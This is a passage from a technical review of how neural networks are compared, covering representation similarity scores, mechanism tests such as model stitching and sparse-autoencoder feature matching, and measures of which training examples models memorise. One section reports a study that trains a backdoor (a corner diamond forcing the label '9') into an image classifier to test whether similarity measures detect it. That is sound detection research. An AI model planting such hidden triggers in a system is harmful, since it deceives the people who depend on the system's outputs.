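*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours fell almost to zero when 2 per cent of the inputs received increasingly large perturbations. The result for neighbours is surprising because, with Euclidean distance, sending 2 per cent of the points far away should lower the score only to about 0.96. Perhaps the test ranked neighbours by dot product, in which case a few very long vectors could become neighbours of almost everything. The paper proposes measures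 that use only the order of similarities, and shows that the proportion of outliers limits how much these measures can change, however extreme the outliers are.

### Tests with a known answer

Baselines show whether a score is high or low, but not whether the measure detects the differences that matter. *ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), is the largest test of this. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The tests based on predictions compare networks that differ only in their seeds, with ten seeds for each architecture and dataset.

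| Test | What a good measure should find |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks closer in accuracy have more similar representations |
| Outputs | Networks with more similar predictions have more similar representations |
| Random labels | Networks trained with the same share of random labels are more alike than networks trained with different shares |
| Shortcuts | Networks are more alike if a planted clue to the label was equally reliable in their training data |
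| Augmentation | Networks are more alike if their training data had the same degree of random alteration |
| Layers | Nearby layers of a network are more alike than distant ones |

No measure did well on every test. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual nearest neighbours. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list.

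The random-label test directly concerns the difference between learning and memorising. A score of 1 means every pair of networks from the same group was more similar than every pair from different groups. Random guessing would score about 0.44 with two groups of five networks and about 0.17 with five groups of five.

| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (text) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
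| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| RSA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes, after scaling to equal size | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Procrustes, without scaling | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

For BERT, leaving out one preprocessing step turned Procrustes from a mediocre measure into a good one. This suggests that the overall size of the activations was related to how much the network had memorised.

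A low score in this test doesn't always mean the measure is inaccurate, because the "known" answer is partly an assumption. For example, when Morcos and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the hidden layers of those networks were no more similar to one another than to those of a network trained on true labels. A measure that correctly reflected this would score lower. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what their networks learn. The benchmark also uses mainly the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

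The tests based on predictions avoid assumptions about training, but the correlations are weak. For ResNet18, the highest correlation between similarity of representations and similarity of accuracy was 0.36, for CKA. For BERT, the correlation for CKA was −0.06. In the accuracy test, the published significance marks begin at about 0.29, the usual threshold for 45 independent pairs. These pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent, and even some of the marked correlations may be due to chance.

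Newer measures have improved some of these results. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing two networks. They convert each layer's similarities between inputs into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk from one input to another, then multiply the layers' matrices. Two inputs are strongly connected in the product if a walk that uses a different layer at each step is likely to lead from one to the other. They then compare the two networks' combined matrices using CKA or a related measure, distance correlation.

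| Test and network | Best of the 24 earlier measures | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, VGG11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Outputs, BERT | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The new measure that did best on ResNet18 uses longer random walks within a single layer. With 45 overlapping pairs, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The improvement on SmolLM2's outputs is larger, but layers spread across the network worked best on the accuracy test, while the deepest layers worked best on the output test. Choosing layers by their benchmark results would raise the scores by chance, just as reporting the best-matching pair does. On a separate benchmark of how BERT models handle unfamiliar sentences, the multi-layer version of CKA also did better than three older measures. On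 one task its rank correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the best older measure.

### What to report

A score should also be stable across samples of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA barely changed between samples of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby inputs varied slightly more, even with samples of 30,000.

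A report of a similarity score should state:

- the networks, seeds and layers compared, and the width of each layer;
- the number and source of the probe inputs, and whether either network trained on them;
- the exact measure, including k, any centring or scaling, and whether CKA is debiased;
- the null baseline, with the number of shuffles and of layer pairs searched;
- the scores of untrained networks and simple input features;
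- the self-agreement ceiling;
- the uncertainty, calculated over networks and not over pairs;
- whether the result survives a different measure and the removal of extreme inputs.

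## Testing whether two networks use the same mechanism

Two networks that make the same predictions may still use different mechanisms. This is possible even when their representations match at one stage of the computation, because the networks may compute those representations differently and their later layers may use them differently.

### One function, two circuits

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task that quite different circuits can solve. Given a list of n numbers between 1 and n, the network must decide whether each number from 1 to n appears exactly once. One circuit sorts the list and checks whether the result is 1, 2, …, n. Another counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number, then checks the counts for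 repeats.

| Input | Sorted list | Answer | Counts of smaller numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 2, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | No | 0, 1, 1 | No |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | No | 0, 1, 2 | Yes |

With n = 3, the two circuits agree on all 27 valid lists. They disagree on the list 4, 5, 6, which is outside the task.

An intervention (a deliberate change to an intermediate result) can distinguish the two circuits using only inputs from the task. If we run both circuits on 3, 1, 2 and swap the first two entries of each intermediate list, the sorting circuit's list becomes 2, 1, 3 and it outputs no. The counting circuit's list becomes 0, 2, 1, which still has no repeats, so it outputs yes. Interventions give the most direct evidence about mechanisms because they show how later steps use an intermediate result.

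### How far function and representation can come apart

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how function relates to representation in networks with two layers and no ReLU, whose output is W₂W₁x. As in other networks, the second layer can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden representation, so the function stays the same. Networks with the same hidden representation can also compute different functions. For example, if two networks both have hidden activations (x₁, x₂), but one outputs their sum and the other their difference, their hidden layers get a perfect score on every similarity measure.

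Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that fit a given training set equally well. Networks with these weights can have almost any hidden representation, and in one example the training items' representations form the outline of an elephant. They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

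Ordinary training does not produce such contrived representations, so something must narrow the choice of solution. Braun and colleagues show that, in the linear case, requiring tolerance of small random errors in the weights would narrow it. Such errors raise the expected loss by an amount that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs. All the solutions that minimise this sum have the same dot products between the hidden representations of the inputs, so their linear CKA is 1. Requiring good performance on new data or tolerance of noisy inputs does not narrow the choice in this way. Networks may therefore have similar representations partly because their training favours small weights and activations, which weight decay encourages.

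They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The fit was only slightly better, on average, when the two networks computed the same function. It depended mainly on which family of solutions each network came from.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It has five steps:

1. Train networks A and B, then freeze their weights.
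2. Choose a layer in each at which to cut.
3. Add a connector, often a single linear layer, that converts A's activations at the cut into the format of B's.
4. Train only the connector, with A's early layers before it and B's later layers after it.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs with B's.

The stitched network computes

stitched(x) = B_late(connector(A_early(x))).

A connector can join network A's early layers to network B's later layers. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as B, then A's early layers preserve the information that B's later layers need, in a form that the connector can translate. Unlike a similarity score, this tests whether B's later layers can use the translated information. But a good result does not show that A and B use the same mechanism.

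The two list-checking circuits demonstrate this. The sorting half of one can feed the repeat check of the other without a connector, because a sorted list contains repeats whenever the original does. In the other direction, the final check passes only on 1, 2, 3, but its input is now a set of counts. A linear connector can add up the three counts and output (total − 2, 2, 3). The total is 3 only when all three numbers differ, so the check passes exactly when it should. Both stitched circuits give the right answer on all 27 lists, but in the second the connector computes the answer itself and passes it on in the format of a sorted list.

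Connectors between image classifiers can do something similar. With ten classes, a connector only needs to read the class from A's activations and produce an activation vector that B's later layers assign to that class. A linear connector can do this near the output of an accurate network, so stitching there is a weak test of whether the two networks use the same mechanism. A more flexible connector could do it at earlier layers, or could reconstruct the input and recompute the output of B's early layers.

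The connector's training objective also affects the result. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training the connector only to produce the right final outputs can overstate similarity, because the connector can exploit irregularities in how the networks make decisions. But training it to reproduce B's activations at the cut can understate similarity, because this penalises differences that don't affect B's later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the connector to reproduce B's activations from the cut up to the second-last layer.

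*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random, untrained weights as a control. Any accuracy the stitched network then reaches does not depend on what A learned. Stitching between two copies of B trained from different seeds would give the accuracy ceiling.

### Matching features

Stitching treats a layer as a whole. Sparse autoencoders divide its activations into parts that researchers can try to match one by one. Individual units are poor candidates for matching, since many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained on one layer's activations h:

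z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero for any one input. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. There are usually far more features than units.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter model that uses a different architecture, Mamba. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the most strongly correlated feature in any layer of Mamba. They also made two comparisons with fewer differences, one with a Pythia model trained from another seed and one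 with the same Pythia model but retrained autoencoders.

| What Pythia's features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of the same Pythia, autoencoders retrained | 0.81 |

The last row gives the method's ceiling, which is its score when a language model is compared with itself. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score is already present there. Changing the architecture lowers the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does, although Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offers twice as many candidates for each match.

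More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive the same tokens, so such matches are weak evidence of how either model processes them. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order and only the seed changed. They paired features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were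 shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Overlap was lower with more features and higher with longer training.

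These results limit what feature matching can show about two models. If a rule pairs only 42 per cent of features when the model stays the same, a 38 per cent match between two models would be almost no evidence that they differ.

The 42 per cent can't serve directly as the ceiling for Wang and colleagues' correlations, though, because one study compared directions and the other activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two can disagree completely. Two features can add the same direction but never be active on the same input, or always be active together and add perpendicular directions. They define the similarity of two features' activations hⱼ and hₖ as

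E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]),

where E is the average over inputs. If one autoencoder splits another's feature evenly into two, each half scores √0.5, or about 0.71, against the original. An average best match of 0.74 could therefore hide a good deal of splitting.

Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. If the rest of the model is linear, this equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two features' effects on the output. Features that are active together can therefore have low causal similarity if they affect the output differently. Causal similarity comes closest to the evidence needed to show that two networks use the same mechanism.

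Good reconstruction does not guarantee shared features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B activations from 50 million tokens of text and another on activations from 500 million. The two reconstructed activations about equally well. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 83 per cent of features, but only 29 per cent also reached the 0.7 threshold.

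Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the model and layer differed and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those features being active less often.

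The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Each autoencoder seems to divide this region along different axes, so comparing groups of features, or the spaces they span, should be more reliable than matching these features individually.

### Testing for equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva's method compares mechanisms without first describing them. They call an algorithmic description of a network's behaviour an interpretation, and any network that the description fits an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

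1. Make two altered copies of each network by changing only components that do not affect the behaviour under study.
2. Take one copy of A and measure how well a linear map converts between its representations and those of A's other copy, then do the same with a copy of B. Record 1 if A's other copy is at least as close, and 0 if not.
3. Do the same starting from a copy of B.
4. Repeat n times, and let s be the sum of all the recorded values.

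congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If copies of the same network are always closer to each other than copies of different networks are, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If the copies of A and B are indistinguishable, each comparison has an equal chance of either result, so s/n and the score are both about 1.

The two directions can also cancel. Suppose A's copies are nearly identical and B's are scattered widely around them. A's copies are closest to each other, but B's copies may be closer to A's than to one another. If so, each round adds 1 for one direction and 0 for the other, and the score is a perfect 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

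Sun and Toneva first tested the score on lists of ten numbers, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. They wrote each algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, then trained 100 networks of different sizes per algorithm to follow the same intermediate steps. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Architectures varied within each algorithm, so the scores did not just reflect architecture. But the training forced networks with the same algorithm to share intermediate results, and networks that learned the algorithm on their own might encode those results less uniformly.

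The second test used ordinary language models and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the models should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten altered versions of each model by changing attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) outside those circuits, and compared their representations of 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

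This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could affect the representations regardless of the mechanism. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with a GPT-2 model. Absolute scores are also hard to compare between experiments. The congruity between general next-word prediction and part-of-speech labelling in GPT-2 was 0.48, which is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms.

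As in stitching, the maps here must be linear. Sun and Toneva point out that if any map between activations and an algorithm's variables is allowed, the algorithm can be made to fit almost any network.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare whole functions using only the weights. Their method requires networks built from multiplication instead of functions such as ReLU. A typical layer computes

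f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where D, L and R are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The output is a polynomial in the inputs, so its coefficients determine what the network does everywhere. A tensor, a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, holds these coefficients.

One network might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) with a single hidden unit, and another x₁·x₁ − x₂·x₂ with two. Their weights can't be lined up, but after terms such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are combined, both give x₁² − x₂². Tensor similarity is

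E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²]),

where the entries of x are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The calculation works from the coefficients and needs no actual inputs. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. The two networks above score 1, while x₁² − x₂² and x₁² score 2/√12, or about 0.58.

In the main test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then used altered training images to teach it to label any picture with a small black diamond in one corner as a 9. This hidden rule, or backdoor, worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on unaltered test images was 81 per cent. They compared saved versions of the network from before and after it learned the backdoor. For each similarity measure, they took the average similarity between versions from the same period and subtracted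 the average between versions from different periods. A larger difference means the measure detects the backdoor more clearly.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on unaltered images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best but requires knowing the trigger. The networks compared are all versions of a single network during one training run, so their units stay in roughly the same positions. This helps the plain comparison of weights, and it means the experiment doesn't test how informative tensor similarity is for networks trained from different seeds.

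Tensor similarity covers inputs that a probe set would miss, but most of those inputs look like random noise. In the online discussion of *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, one reader objected that for language models, differences on random strings could dominate the score. The reply was that detecting these differences is an advantage, and that the formula also allows weighting by a real dataset.

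The measure does not identify mechanisms, although that is its stated purpose. It gives a perfect score to the one-unit and two-unit networks, even though they compute x₁² − x₂² by different steps. It could show that two networks behave alike on every input, which no finite probe set can do, but it works only for an architecture that few current models use.

### Carrying a finding to another network

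Suppose a researcher finds that removing one feature stops a language model from continuing repeated phrases, and wants to know whether a second model works the same way. Similarity scores can suggest where to look, but the claim needs its own test in the second model:

1. Look for features in the second model that are active on the same inputs, and keep those that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.
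2. Remove each candidate and measure how the second model's output changes.
3. Compare the change with the effect of removing random features that are active equally often.
4. Include inputs or interventions for which other plausible mechanisms predict a different result.
5. Repeat the test on models trained from other seeds before extending the claim to the whole architecture.

If no single feature matches, the researcher should try removing groups of features before concluding that the second model lacks the mechanism.

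Even when two networks share a mechanism, testing for it may require a different intervention in each. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba continues repeated patterns with a circuit much like the one in transformers, but often stores information about a token one position later, when it reads the next token. An intervention copied from a transformer could miss the circuit unless it is moved one position later.

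## Measuring and comparing which examples networks memorise

Which training examples a network has memorised is harder to observe than its predictions, representations or mechanisms, which all concern what it does with an input. A classifier may label a training photograph of a bee correctly because it memorised that photograph, or because it learned what bees look like from hundreds of others. The label is the same either way, so researchers need evidence of how the network would have labelled the photograph if it had not been in the training data.

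### The memorisation score

The memorisation score compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it:

score of example i = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i).

The probabilities are taken over seeds. If 95 per cent of networks label a photograph correctly after training on it, and 20 per cent do so without having seen it, its score is 0.75. A typical photograph that nearly every network labels correctly, with or without training on it, scores close to 0.

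Leaving out one example at a time is impractical. For 50,000 examples, estimates with a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a much cheaper method:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing 70 per cent of it.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not.
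4. Subtract the second group's accuracy on that example from the first group's.

Every network helps to estimate the score of every example. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 copies of ResNet50. About 2,800 of these trained on any given photograph and 1,200 did not, so the score of 0.75 above would have a standard error of about 0.012. Of the training photographs, 18,099 (36 per cent) scored above 0.25. Unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled images scored highest.

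Networks like these fit almost all their training images, so the first probability is usually close to 1. The score is then roughly how often networks trained without an image mislabel it, so it measures how badly the rest of the dataset predicts that image's label. With random labels in ten classes, the score is about 0.9 for every image and every architecture. Networks fitted to the same random labels have therefore memorised the same examples, even though they disagree on new images.

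The score describes a training procedure rather than a single network, because it averages over thousands of networks. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that starts from one network. They trained it on all the images, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those later left out of the subsets, and most of the memorising had apparently happened in those layers.

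### The extraction test

Training thousands of large language models is out of the question, and researchers often want to study one particular model that already exists. The extraction test needs only that model and some of its training text:

1. Cut a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each.
2. Give the model the prefix.
3. Let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token.
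4. Count the passage as memorised if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

A more informative version calculates the probability that the model would produce the suffix if it sampled each token from its predicted probabilities. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, each given all the text before it. Even if every token has a probability of 90 per cent, the product is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorised if this probability is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires a geometric mean of about 87 per cent per token.

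The two versions can give different results. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 99.9 per cent except one, which has 45 per cent while a synonym has 50. The exact-match test fails, yet the model would reproduce the passage in about 43 per cent of attempts. Conversely, if every correct token is the most probable one but has a probability of only 40 per cent, the exact-match test succeeds even though the whole suffix has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

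The result also depends on where the passage is cut, since a model may fail to continue from one word but succeed from the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore move a window of about 100 tokens through a book ten characters at a time. For *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, this gives about 27,000 overlapping tests, whose results can be plotted by position in the book.

### Different definitions, different examples

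Repeated text can count as memorised under one definition and not under another. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the memorisation score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replacing the correct label with the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A news item written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A report on stock options scored 0.04, because models that never saw it had learned its template from many near-copies from the same website.

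Exact copies of a document lower its memorisation score by a predictable amount. If a document has nine copies elsewhere in the data, a random quarter of the data has a 7.5 per cent chance (0.75⁹) of containing none of them. If seeing one copy is enough to learn the text, the document's score cannot exceed 0.075. Copies have the opposite effect in an extraction test, because repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text. Garbled documents also get low memorisation scores, because even models trained on them could not predict them.

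Predictable text causes a similar problem. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", which a model can complete from context without having stored any particular document. It proposes counting a string as memorised only if the model predicts it better than a model trained on the rest of the data ever could. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a related problem in a test of 965 training documents. The model seldom reproduced the second half of a document from the first, but it came closer for program code and for documents that repeat the same content in several languages. In both cases, the structure of the text makes some overlap likely even without memorisation.

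Two definitions of memorisation can give almost unrelated scores. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* also scored each CIFAR-100 image by how often its extra layer could learn that image's arbitrary label, averaged over 50 training runs. Repeated estimates for the same images correlated at about 0.9, so the measure is stable, but the scores correlated at only 0.08 with those from Feldman and Zhang's method.

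If a dataset contains two near-identical photographs that look unlike everything else in it, a network may store details of both. Each still gets a low memorisation score, because training on the other is enough to predict its label. The random-label measure instead depends on whether the features single out an image, regardless of its true label. A claim that two networks memorised the same examples is therefore clear only if it specifies the test.

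### Overlap and its chance level

Once each network has a set of memorised examples, comparing the sets is simple. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) already trained models from the Pythia family on one million passages of web text. By the exact-match extraction test, the model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 1,698 passages (pooled over three runs), and the one with 12 billion memorised 3,327. The two sets had 1,372 passages in common.

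If the smaller model's set (A) and the larger model's set (B) were independent random samples of the N passages tested, their expected overlap would be |A| × |B| / N, or 5.6 passages.

| Statistic | Formula | Measured | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | \|A ∩ B\| | 1,372 | 5.6 |
| Containment of A in B | \|A ∩ B\| / \|A\| | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| Containment of B in A | \|A ∩ B\| / \|B\| | 0.41 | 0.002 |
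| Jaccard similarity | \|A ∩ B\| / \|A ∪ B\| | 0.38 | 0.001 |

Jaccard similarity looks low here mainly because the sets differ in size. It would be only 0.51 even if the larger model had memorised everything the smaller one did. Containment is the better choice when one network memorises much more than the other, but it should be reported with the sizes of both sets, since the set for a network that memorised every example would contain any other network's set.

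The Jaccard similarity expected by chance is higher when networks memorise more examples. Two random sets that each contain 36 per cent of the CIFAR-100 photographs would have a similarity of about 0.22.

Independent random choice is also a lenient baseline. Some passages are easier for almost any model to memorise, so some overlap beyond chance is expected. A stricter baseline draws random sets from passages that are equally compressible or repeated equally often.

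### Where networks agree

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang compared the memorised sets of four architectures on CIFAR-100, using 2,000 networks for each estimate. At most score thresholds, ResNet50's memorised set overlapped strongly with those of ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100. Two separate estimates for ResNet50, which set the ceiling for this comparison, agreed almost perfectly. The sets differed more between architectures whose accuracies differed more, as expected if the score is mostly the error rate on unseen images. The result is good evidence that the same photographs are hard for different architectures to predict from the rest of the data. Because the scores are averaged over seeds, it doesn't show how much two individual networks have in common.

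The extraction results concern individual models, and within a family they agree closely. Borkar and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B also memorised 96 per cent of the passages that Pythia 1B memorised. All three runs of the 1.4B model memorised a common core of passages, where chance would produce practically no overlap. But the three runs began from the same pretrained model, so they had much more in common than networks trained from scratch.

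The memorised passages also overlapped when models had different training objectives. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). A distilled Pythia 1.4B memorised only 706 passages, 676 of which both the teacher and an ordinarily fine-tuned 1.4B model had also memorised. When Borkar and colleagues removed all 706 from the data and distilled again, the new student memorised only four others. Which passages are memorised therefore seems to depend mostly on the passages themselves, since a model with a fixed quota of memorised text would have replaced the missing passages with the next easiest ones.

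These were fine-tuning experiments, but a check on pretraining gave a similar result. Pythia 12B had memorised 76 per cent of 2,785 passages that Pythia 2.8B memorised from one stretch of its original training data, compared with about 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

The same pattern appears in models other than Pythia. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes on the same data. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, memorised between 93 and 95 per cent of what the smallest, with half a billion, had memorised.

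Evidence from books is harder to interpret because developers choose their own training data. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984*. A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* passed the test in every size of the original Llama, with a probability of up to 35 per cent. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. It reports that the amounts reproduced from each book correlate at 0.90 or more between models, and that overlap in the exact words reaches 90 to 97 per cent of the ceiling set by each model's agreement with itself.

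### A report of no overlap between families

However, Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same million passages, and they report that the sets memorised by Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 did not overlap. They attribute this to differences in how the architectures process text, including how they split it into tokens.

Zero is a surprising number, because even unrelated choices would overlap. The small models memorised 0.17 per cent of the passages (Pythia 1.4B), 0.40 per cent (OLMo-2 1B) and 0.86 per cent (Qwen-3 1.7B). The large ones memorised 0.33 per cent (Pythia 12B), 8.90 per cent (OLMo-2 7B) and 3.45 per cent (Qwen-3 8B). Independent random choice from a million passages would then give these overlaps:

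| Families compared | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OLMo-2 | 7 | 294 |
| Pythia and Qwen-3 | 15 | 114 |
| OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 | 34 | 3,070 |
| All three at once | 0.06 | 10 |

When the sets are small and their expected overlap is μ, the probability of no overlap is about e^−μ. This is roughly 1 in 900 for the small Pythia and OLMo-2 models and effectively zero for the large ones.

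"No overlap" appears to mean that no two families' sets share a passage, since Borkar and colleagues compare the families in pairs and describe their selections as "mutually exclusive". If it meant only that no passage was in all three sets, the result would be unremarkable for the small models, but the large models would still be expected to have about ten passages in common.

The true expected overlap should be even higher. All three families memorised mainly compressible text, and the compressed sizes of the same passages, measured with each family's tokeniser, correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. If each model's memorised passages were a random draw from the most compressible tenth, every pairwise figure in the table would be ten times larger. For the overlap to be zero, the models would have to memorise systematically different passages. It is hard to see how an architecture could cause that,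 since no model had information about what the others had memorised.

A mismatch between the tested passages is a more likely explanation. Borkar and colleagues cut passages by counting tokens, and the three families split text differently. If one tokeniser averages 4.2 characters per token and another 4.6, the first model's suffix runs from about character 210 to 420, and the second's from about 230 to 460. Even if both models had memorised the whole passage, their suffixes would be different strings, so a search for identical suffixes would find almost no matches.

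Long documents make the problem worse. If software cuts a continuous stream of text into pieces of 256 tokens, the pieces in this example differ in length by about 100 characters, so after ten or eleven pieces the two streams are a whole piece apart. Passage number 5,000 for one family would then be different text from passage number 5,000 for another. But comparing passages by number would give an overlap near the chance level, so an exact zero fits a comparison of text strings better.

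The paper does not describe how it matched passages across families, and it reports no control for tokenisation. Models in the same family share a tokeniser, so a mismatch between tokenisers would produce the pattern the paper found, which was strong overlap within families and none between them.

Borkar and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on the passages that other families had memorised. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a memorised passage has a perplexity close to 1. The perplexities were high, which counts against a simple matching error. If all the models had trained on the same passages with slightly different cuts, we would expect at least some passages to have low perplexity for two families. Perhaps the families really are very different, or perhaps separate tokenisation gave them partly different training passages,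 which would explain both results.

Using the windows that Cooper and colleagues apply to books would largely answer the question. A character in the training text would count as memorised if it lay in any suffix that the model reproduced, and researchers could compare models by character position. It would also help to train one architecture with two tokenisers, and two architectures with one tokeniser. Until someone runs such a test, the reported zero is weak evidence that architecture determines which examples a model memorises.

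### What makes a passage memorable

Repetition in the training data is a property of the text, so it should make different model families memorise the same passages. Borkar and colleagues set repetition aside because their web text contained no duplicate passages, but shorter phrases can still recur in such text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith counted how often each run of eight tokens in a passage's suffix appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. They compared passages that the model had memorised with others that were initially just as hard for it and that it had begun to learn just as fast.

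| Fine-tuning data (Pythia 1.4B, fast-learned passages) | Median repeats, memorised | Median repeats, not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (FineWeb) | 539 | 34 |
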